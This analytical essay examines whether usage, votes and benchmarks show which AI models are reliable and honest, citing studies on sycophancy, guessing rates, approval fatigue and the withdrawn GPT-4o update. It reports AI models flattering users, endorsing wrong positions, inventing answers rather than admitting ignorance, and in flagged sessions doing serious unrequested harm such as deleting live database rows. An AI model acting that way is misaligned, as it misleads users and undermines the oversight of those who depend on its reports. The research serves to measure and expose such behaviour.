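Developers' choices between models are better evidence than counts of their complaints. If a developer's standards rise equally for Claude and GPT, she may complain more about both but still prefer the same one.

### Retries, switching and permission

Failures can make an unreliable model look popular in usage data. If a developer reruns a job until it succeeds, a model with a success rate of p needs 1/p runs on average, which is 1.11 runs at 90 percent and 1.67 at 60 percent. If each run uses the same number of tokens, the less reliable model processes 50 percent more tokens for the same amount of finished work. Reruns would inflate its request count and spending in the same way.

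Switching to another model after a failure seems a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, but a developer who switches at the first failure will often abandon a good model. A model that succeeds 95 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in ten jobs. The next model may look better only because she tried it during an easier week.

Many developers trust agents to change files and run commands on their computers. Claude Code originally asked for permission before doing either, so the permissions people give show what they are willing to let it do unsupervised. According to The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions, and people gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started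 with the permission prompts switched off. When prompts did appear, users approved 97 percent of them.

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't show whether developers read the commands and found almost all of them safe or had stopped reading. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 percent, almost the same as someone who approves everything without reading. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

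The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic was also arguing for a new mode in which software reviews each action instead of the user. Still, the result suggests that high approval rates are poor evidence that a model has earned its users' trust. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read them. Plan rejections are therefore more useful evidence, although a developer may reject a plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

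From August 14, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans began in the new mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. The share of sessions without permission prompts should therefore have risen sharply that month, even if nobody trusted Claude more than before.

### Does unexplained usage measure reliability?

Suppose the demand model uses a language model's capability, price and other measured features to predict that developers will use it for 10 billion tokens in a week, but they use it for 15 billion. If the capability scores already cover what the language model can do, the extra 5 billion tokens might show that developers have found it unusually reliable. The gap would then be a convenient measure of reliability, because it would combine the experience of thousands of developers without anyone having to run a test.

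In the retry example, repeated runs alone could raise usage from 10 billion tokens to 15 billion. We could treat the unexplained usage as a measure of reliability only if we knew that satisfied customers add more to it than repeated runs do.

Developers' use of a tool also depends on whether they have heard of it. According to JetBrains, 27 percent of developers had heard of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in January 2026, and 3 percent used it at work. By the middle of the year, 65 percent had heard of it and 16 percent used it. Awareness grew by a factor of 2.4, and the share of people who used Codex among those who had heard of it grew by a factor of 2.2. Slightly more than half of the roughly fivefold growth in use (on a logarithmic scale) therefore accompanied greater awareness. The rest could reflect better results, but JetBrains suggests that Codex's larger usage allowances also attracted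 advanced users.

Being well known isn't enough to keep users. In one survey, 79 percent of developers knew of GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, but the share using it at work fell from 29 to 21 percent in a year. Cursor became better known between January and the summer, while its use dropped from 18 to 12 percent. Some users may have left because of bad experiences, but others probably left because Claude Code improved or their employer changed its contract.

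The demand model's constant for each company partly accounts for brand, but it also absorbs any reliability the company's models share. If all of Anthropic's models are unusually dependable, the effect on the constant will look the same as that of a trusted name. Subtracting the constant leaves the differences in demand between Claude models, which depend partly on which of them popular apps use by default.

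About 80 percent of the developers who use Claude Code at work use it more than any other AI coding tool, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They have connected it to their projects, written instructions for it and learned its commands, so some of their loyalty may also come from habit and the trouble of replacing it.

Developers can also get more reliable results from a model as they get used to it. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing shape and weight, so the cook has to relearn it each time. For example, a developer who has worked with one model for months may know that it stops following earlier instructions in long sessions, so she keeps her sessions short. She gets better results than a newcomer would, and she would lose some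 of that advantage by switching. Her loyalty is then good evidence that the model is reliable for her, but weaker evidence that it would be reliable for someone else.

Unexplained usage is therefore a reason to test a model for reliability, but a poor substitute for testing it. Researchers could add a direct measure of reliability to the regression, such as the share of tasks a model gets right in all eight runs. If two models had the same average score and price, and developers used the more consistent one more, that would be some evidence that they notice and value consistency.

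### Failures that barely affect usage

Some failures are too rare to have a noticeable effect on usage. Suppose an agent deletes important data once in every 10,000 jobs. If each developer gives it 500 jobs, about 5 percent of them will see this happen. Even if they all leave immediately, the agent loses only that 5 percent of its users. A typical leading model on OpenRouter loses half of its revenue share in twelve weeks, or about 5.6 percent a week, so the loss would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary week's decline.

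The other 9,510 developers can each truthfully report 500 jobs without a disaster. But 500 clean jobs rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.6 percent, which is 60 times the agent's actual rate.

Rare failures can account for most of the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most of an agent's failures are typically harmless while a few are catastrophic. If 999 failures cost $2 each to fix and one costs $50,000, the average cost is $52, and the single bad failure accounts for 96 percent of the total. A developer who has seen only twenty of these failures will most likely think each one costs $2.

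Other failures appear too late to affect a developer's decision to leave a model. An agent might write code in March that works until the company's customer list outgrows it in September, when the developer has probably already moved to a newer model. This delay may also be affecting whole companies. DORA, a research program on how organizations deliver software, linked AI adoption to both faster delivery and greater instability, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Companies would see the extra speed at once, but might not connect later breakdowns with a particular model.

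Failures that nobody notices don't reduce usage, and growing trust can make them more common. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5 percent of jobs. A developer who checks every job will find about 50 mistakes in 1,000 jobs. If she then checks only one job in ten, she will find about five in the next 1,000. The agent will seem ten times as reliable as before, although it makes just as many mistakes, and she may well give it more work.

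Finding such failures requires reviewing what the agent did. Between May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model review Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions where users had approved each action by hand, Claude did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4 percent in flagged sessions where software reviewed the actions. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often Claude does serious harm in ordinary use.

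## Can usage show which models are honest?

If an agent deletes rows from a live database, somebody will eventually notice the damage. But a user may never discover that a chatbot gave a wrong date or praised a weak business plan, and may like the chatbot better for the praise.

Calling a model honest can mean at least three things. One is factual accuracy, or how often its statements are true. Another is admitting ignorance. A third is avoiding sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might answer most medical questions correctly, invent a drug dose when it lacks the information, and still tell a patient plainly that his diet is bad.

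Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when her great-grandfather's ship reached New York and what it thinks of the family history she is writing. She could look up the date in the port's records, but she is asking the chatbot so she doesn't have to. She will notice if it says it doesn't know, but if it invents a date, she can't tell that it should have admitted ignorance. She can also see that it praises her writing, but not whether it would have praised a stranger's draft as much. To find out, she could start a new chat and say that someone else wrote it.

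Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had GPT-5.4-mini comment on the same poems, arguments and mathematical work with and without a remark from the user. Excluding ties, the comments became more positive in 94.7 percent of comparisons when the user claimed to like the work and in 2.2 percent when the user claimed to dislike it. Naveed and Fain also described each of 1,591 personal conflicts to the model twice, once from each side. In about a quarter of the conflicts, the model assured both parties that they were not at fault, and either party would have seen only the answer that reassured them.

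### Ratings of flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 47 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 percent of these posts.

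They then ran two experiments to see how people respond to such answers. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these Reddit conflicts and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was among people who got the sycophantic version.

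| What people rated | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The 9 percent difference in quality is about half a point on a seven-point scale. People called the sycophantic version "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other version. Many therefore seem to have believed they were getting honest advice, rather than knowingly choosing flattery, so their higher trust in the sycophantic version is poor evidence that they could rely on its advice.

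There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The researchers asked people whether they would use the model again, but did not observe whether they did. And in the second experiment, the non-sycophantic version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have preferred the sycophantic version just because the alternative scolded them, perhaps unfairly, since the conflicts were ambiguous. The first experiment avoids this problem because its critical answers matched the forum's judgment, but its participants had no stake in the conflict.

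*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison. In the study, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

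The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen version understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Wanting to feel understood is a good reason to choose a model to talk to, but a usage ranking would record the choice without the reason. The other 45.4 percent preferred one of the two less flattering versions, so a flattering model wouldn't be everyone's choice even in conversations about personal problems.

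Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some had twelve conversations with one of the three versions, and a control group had none. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than among users of the neutral version. Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70.

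These harms are small, and the researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic version didn't reduce the time people spent with others or worsen their mood. But users felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. A company that looked only at how much users valued the chatbot would see an improvement and have no reason to ask about their friendships.

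Naveed and Fain compared people's ratings with a test of accuracy. They wrote instructions for three versions of GPT-5.4-mini and left a fourth without any. They first tested all four on ordinary knowledge questions, then on questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, each with one of the versions.

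| Version | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct after pressure from the user | Satisfaction compared with the objective version (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

These versions do almost equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, so a benchmark made of such questions would not show the difference either. Users noticed a difference, but they were least satisfied with the version that kept its correct answers. They also found it less respectful than the other three and trusted it less than the version without special instructions.

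The strongly sycophantic version gave in to the user far more often than the one without instructions, but its ratings were no better. A developer may therefore gain little by making an already agreeable model more sycophantic. Choosing models by popularity might favor those about as agreeable as today's, rather than increasingly agreeable ones.

The accuracy scores come from factual questions, whereas people rated discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have been colder, and a warmer, equally firm version might have done better. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Another language model rated the final emails about equally good in all four groups.

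### When agreement is correct

A model is sometimes right to agree with a user. If she mentions that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains and asks how long to cook pasta there, a good model will agree with her. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* when they reanalyzed three collections of human preferences. HH-RLHF contains comparisons of answers that paid workers made for Anthropic, Chatbot Arena contains votes by the site's visitors, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the user's claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them.

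| The answer people preferred was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time in the first two collections and 52 percent in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable. When an Arena user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer won 14.2 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and such votes reward a model for being right. Arena voters also favor accurate answers in general, especially over very inaccurate ones.

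Moral and personal claims are the exception. When an Arena user made an invalid claim of this kind, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 points more often. The margin was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task matters, because Arena's visitors choose the answer they like, while Community Alignment's raters may have thought more about values.

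These results fit the experiments better than they first appear to, because Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, where the preference for undeserved agreement is strongest in the Arena data. Their finding that people rate sycophantic answers 9 percent higher shouldn't be applied to programming or cooking. Two Arena answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been longer or clearer, and the reanalysis doesn't adjust for this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues work at Meta, which develops its own models.

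They found a larger effect when a chatbot knows something about its user. They gave 14 models a short profile of the person asking, then a question that invited undeserved agreement. The profile raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may therefore flatter its regular users more than it would flatter a tester with no history. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect on real users could be larger or smaller.

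### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users liked it in tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. For the GPT‑4o update, it added a rating based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main rating, which had limited sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

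Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns, and the results suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they had no measurements to support this because none of the tests before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

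OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage, user feedback and other signals that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

The test before release is strong evidence against treating popularity as a sign of honesty. Real users' ratings, direct comparisons and usage patterns favored the version that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. Yet user feedback after the release helped expose the problem within days, perhaps because people tired of the flattery, or because a few striking examples spread among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI published no figures from either stage, so we can't tell which.

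Sycophancy can also come from sources other than user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on ratings from an automated judge rather than users, and told the judge to reward qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. After training, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent when the judge rewarded the opposite qualities.

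Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some of them from people whose work routines had broken. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. It later explained that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026).

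OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI's percentage refers to weekly users, the number would be several times larger, since ChatGPT had about 700 million of them in mid-2025. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model, according to Small (2026), and some described it as a friend or a spouse.

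Neither GPT-4o's 0.1 percent share nor the petition to keep it is good evidence about its honesty. Most of the other 99.9 percent of users probably used whatever model ChatGPT gave them and never compared it with GPT-4o. The petition shows that a few people wanted GPT-4o very badly, but they may have valued it for its warmth, its help with creative work or its flattery. They were also defending the version that OpenAI restored in April 2025, not the update it had withdrawn.

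### Thumbs up before the regret

Anthropic has published data on how people rate conversations that could weaken their own judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three risks: that the conversation might lead the user to false beliefs, make a moral judgment for them, or take over a personal decision. For example, some users asked Claude to write every message in a romance and apparently sent its words unchanged. Severe cases of the most common risk, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

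The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern held in every subject area, so it isn't just the result of people giving kinder ratings to conversations about certain subjects, such as relationships.

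In conversations that showed signs of actual harm, users gave a much smaller share of thumbs up than average when they had acted on Claude's words or accepted its moral judgment in ways that went against their own values. Users expressed regret in many of these conversations, and some who had sent messages written by Claude complained that "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most of them kept those beliefs.

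A rating can reflect a harm only if the user notices it before rating. A man who asks Claude to write an angry letter to his brother may press thumbs up when he reads it and later regret sending it. Continued use can also reflect harms that users notice later, because he can stop using Claude months afterwards. But someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory has no reason to leave, and may become one of its most loyal users.

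The study can't show that the risky advice itself earned the higher ratings, because people choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses in training to predict human preferences. On prompts designed to invite risky answers, choosing the answers it scored highest neither increased nor greatly reduced the share of risky ones. At least in this test, the model's scores favored risky answers less than users' ratings did.

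### How often a model guesses

To find out whether users favor honest models, we need a measure of honesty that doesn't depend on users' opinions. AA-Omniscience measures factual accuracy and whether models admit ignorance, but not whether they flatter users. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) created it at Artificial Analysis, writing 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions.

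The model has no internet access or other tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate, called the guessing rate here, as:

guessing rate = incorrect/(incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

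The correct answers are missing from this formula, so the rate shows what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. It doesn't show how many of its answers are wrong. The difference is large in the 2025 results, from which the last two columns of this table follow:

| Model (2025) | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
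|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku was far more likely than GPT-5 to decline a question it couldn't answer. But it could answer far fewer questions correctly, so the answers it did give were wrong slightly more often. A user would have had no reason to find Haiku more truthful unless she gave it credit for the questions it declined.

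A low guessing rate doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier version of its ranking, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1 percent. High scores on other tests don't guarantee a low rate. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong results on the Intelligence Index guessed often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well on AA-Omniscience.

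### Guessing rates beside votes and usage

The rates for four leading models in fall 2026 differ widely. The table compares these rates with the models' rankings on Arena and OpenRouter.

| Model | Guessing rate (effort setting) | Arena text ranking, Nov 22 | OpenRouter token ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% (maximum) | missing (not in first 15) | below 4th in the week to Nov 22 |
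| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% (maximum) | 5th | 4th in early December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% (high) | 1st | below 4th in the week to Nov 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% (high) | 2nd | missing |

Four models are too few to tell us much about whether votes or usage reflect honesty. The two models that guess least are at the top of Arena, which could be a reason to trust voters, and one could argue against trusting usage because Claude Opus 5.5 reached the top four on OpenRouter although it guesses half the time when it doesn't know. But a correlation across four models would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. To have a good chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, we would need about 85 models, and more if several came from the same company.

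Google made both of the models with low rates, so anything else its models share, such as style or price, could explain their success with voters equally well. GPT-6.2 Astra was also only days old on November 22, and the comparison leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most used model on OpenRouter.

Guessing rates can also change faster than usage does. According to Artificial Analysis, the rate at maximum effort fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Two months later, it was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Since a model's share on OpenRouter takes more than five weeks to get halfway to a new level, usage in any week partly reflects what people thought of earlier versions. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at 11 percent at high effort and 4 percent at medium effort, but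 OpenRouter's counts don't separate the two.

Even with a hundred models, the result would be hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers on AA-Omniscience than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. If people used Astra heavily, they might be choosing it for its knowledge and putting up with its guesses, or they might not have noticed the guesses.

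The problems users do notice may have little to do with facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, collected mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, though not through a survey. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Users can easily see when a model has done the wrong task, so a low usage share for Astra could reflect this complaint rather than its guessing.

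Suppose a user asks two models the same 100 questions, and each model lacks the answers to the same five. A model that guesses 59 percent of the time in such cases gives her about three wrong answers and responds "I don't know" to the other two. A model that guesses 4 percent of the time usually responds "I don't know" to all five. If she checks none of the answers, she sees only that the second model fails to answer more often, and she may well prefer the first.

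### Buyers who check

A user who catches some of the wrong answers might choose differently. Suppose that each time a model admits ignorance, she spends $1 worth of time looking up the answer, and that each wrong answer costs her $10. She notices a share s of the wrong answers. On a question the model can't answer, admitting ignorance costs her $1. A guess seems to cost her only 10s dollars on average, because she doesn't count the errors she never finds. She will therefore prefer the model that admits ignorance only if

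10s > 1, or s > 10%.

If she notices 5 percent of the errors, a guess seems to cost her 50 cents, so she chooses the model that guesses, although each wrong guess actually costs her $10. The threshold is the cost of an admission divided by the cost of an error. For errors that cost $100, she would need to notice only one in a hundred. Usage is therefore more likely to favor honest models where mistakes are expensive and easy to find. (Some guesses also turn out to be right, which makes guessing look even better to her.)

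A company can estimate how many errors a model makes by checking a random sample, without finding most of them. Suppose an insurer uses a model to read 100,000 claim forms and has its staff check 2,000 of them at random. They will find about 20 mistakes if the model misreads 1 percent of forms, which implies about 1,000 in total, or about 40 if it misreads 2 percent, which implies about 2,000. Unlike the user above, the insurer takes into account the 98 percent of mistakes it doesn't find. If it stays with a model after a fair comparison, that decision is evidence that the model is accurate on that task.

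The demand estimates from OpenRouter are consistent with this argument, since greater capability raised use far more for programming, where people can run the code, than for trivia. But the estimates measure the effect of capability on use, not the effect of honesty.

Checking for flattery is harder because there is often no correct answer to compare against. A publisher that uses a model to assess manuscripts could submit the same weak novel several times, with and without a note from a proud author. It has a reason to, because it loses money on books that the model overpraises. Someone who asks for advice about a marriage can't try two different pieces of advice and compare the results, and may not want to.

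Buyers who test models for honesty will reward it only if dishonesty harms them. The company behind a companion app could measure sycophancy carefully and still choose the more flattering model, because its income depends on users coming back. Its heavy use of that model would reflect a well-informed choice, made partly because the model flatters.

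## How can the sources be combined into better evidence?

If test scores, votes and usage all favor the same model, a buyer has more reason to choose it. How much more depends on whether all three could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two models seem equally promising, each source picks the better one 70 percent of the time, and all three pick model A. If their errors are independent, the probability that A is better is

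0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

If the three sources always make the same errors, the probability stays at 0.70, because the second and third only repeat the first.

### Errors that several sources share

User reviews add very little to usage figures. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.9999 between the numbers of positive reviews and conversations across 1,000 popular medical chatbots. Neither number had a clear relationship with how much the chatbots made up. For conversations, the correlations with four automatic measures of fabrication were all between −0.04 and 0.01. Unreliable measures could hide a real relationship, but the result is consistent with patients' difficulty in spotting medical errors.

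A preference for confident, well-presented answers affects more of the sources. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines Arena votes on math problems with one right answer. When only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74 percent of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner in 56 percent of cases, apparently because they preferred one style of explanation.

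Experts can have the same weakness. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians with and without advice from a language model. The physicians resisted wrong advice 92 percent of the time when it had no citation, but only 35 percent of the time when it had one. A model that cites sources persuasively could therefore impress voters, paying users and physicians alike, so agreement among these groups would be weaker evidence than it seems. Language models that grade other models may share the weakness, since developers train them partly on people's ratings.

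One source can also influence another. If developers try whichever model leads a benchmark, its usage goes up partly because of its score.

Agreement between sources is more convincing when their reasons also match. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a medical answer that both a clinician and a language model judged incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model's was that it lacked warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia. A table of verdicts would count this as agreement, although each had missed the omission the other identified.

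### A procedure for disagreements

When two rankings disagree about a model, these steps can help to find out why:

1. Fix the task, and compare the models only on that kind of work.
2. Put usage in one unit, preferably money if the question is what users value.
3. Account for price, and for which models each customer could choose.
4. Split usage by type of user, so that one large app doesn't look like thousands of customers.
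5. Look for a quality that one source can detect and the other can't.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a good model to try this on. In early December 2026, it processed more than six times as many tokens on OpenRouter as Claude Opus 5.5, even though it scored 32 on the Intelligence Index and Opus scored 59.

The task matters because half of the index covers science and general knowledge, while agents account for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. An agent that sorts support tickets doesn't have to solve hard physics problems. Ranking models on a single type of task can change the order a lot. In the votes from spring and summer 2025 that Jung and colleagues studied, no Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. A buyer should therefore compare DeepSeek and Opus on tasks like her own before worrying about the 27-point gap.

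Ranking models by revenue instead of tokens could put Opus ahead of DeepSeek. That would happen if Opus customers pay more than roughly six or seven times as much per token. In November, OpenRouter customers paid on average about eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

Price probably explains much of DeepSeek's lead in tokens, but perhaps not all. The lowest demand estimate implies that a model at an eighth of the price gets about four times as many tokens as an equally capable rival. DeepSeek got more than six times as many despite a much lower score. The real price gap may be larger than the average, and OpenRouter's count leaves out companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic.

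Splitting the users helps a little in explaining DeepSeek's lead. In late October, its models also led by number of requests, and agents make only about a fifth of requests, so the lead doesn't come only from agents that reread long histories. It could still come from a few large apps. OpenRouter could check this by recalculating the ranking without its biggest customers.

The index leaves out price and speed, and token counts don't reveal errors that nobody notices. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that DeepSeek does a lot of routine work well enough at a low price. If so, it should do nearly as well as Opus on a sample of that work. A buyer can test this by giving both models 200 of her own jobs and checking the results. If DeepSeek fails much more often, its customers may be accepting the failures, missing them or paying for repeated attempts.

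### Assigning models at random

Customers choose models for many reasons besides quality, such as price and reputation. If a product picks the model at random, those reasons can't explain why one model does better than another.

For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a free add-on for a popular code editor. As a programmer typed, it showed two ways to continue the code, from two models in random order, and counted the one she accepted as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, but only between −0.15 and 0.10 with three coding benchmarks. With ten models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so even the 0.62 is uncertain.

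The votes come from people doing their own work, which is a big advantage over an ordinary arena. But programmers have to wait for the slower of the two models, and they accept fewer suggestions when they wait longer. The median voter chose within seven seconds, so the votes can't reflect a bug that would take an hour to find.

A company can also assign each user to one model for a longer period. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind at Microsoft, most of which lasted at least a week. The experiments measured whether users accepted a suggestion and whether the code was still there five minutes later. The table compares a new model with the system it was meant to replace, first with the new model alone and then with changes to how the editor displays suggestions.

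| Measure per user | New model alone | New model with editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% (not significant) | +4.4% (not significant) |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% | −10.1% |
| Accepted characters still there after five minutes | −11.6% | −2.4% (not significant) |

Counting only accepted suggestions would have hidden the new model's problems. Changes to the editor also turned a rise in dismissals into a fall with the same model. So when two models run in different products, a difference in their usage may come from the products.

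The team compared its offline tests with the results of 20 such experiments. It found no statistically significant correlations after adjusting for the number of comparisons. With at most ten experiments in each of two groups, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance.

These experiments need a product with many users, and the company that owns it decides what to publish. Gong and colleagues tried 24 candidate models and reported twelve measures for each experiment. If twelve independent measures each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent. The 10.1 percent fall in dismissals is no longer significant after correcting for this. Even in a perfect experiment, a model would have an advantage if users didn't notice its mistakes.

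### Waiting for the outcome

Asking people for a rating after they know the outcome can reveal some of those mistakes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop for imaginary products with a chatbot's help. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Everyone rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers found out whether their product met the requirement.

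Half the people used a version trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, although one version often misled people about the products. In the second ratings, the versions differed by more than a point.

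Emotional benefits can also depend on when they are measured. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a relationship-seeking chatbot improved users' mood at first, but the benefit faded over repeated sessions and their psychosocial health did not improve.

In the shopping experiment, people learned the outcome within minutes. For real advice about a career or an investment, researchers might have to wait years, and many participants would drop out. Luck also affects later ratings, since good advice can turn out badly. And some outcomes never become known, such as whether a family historian's date for a ship's arrival was right.

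### Expert audits

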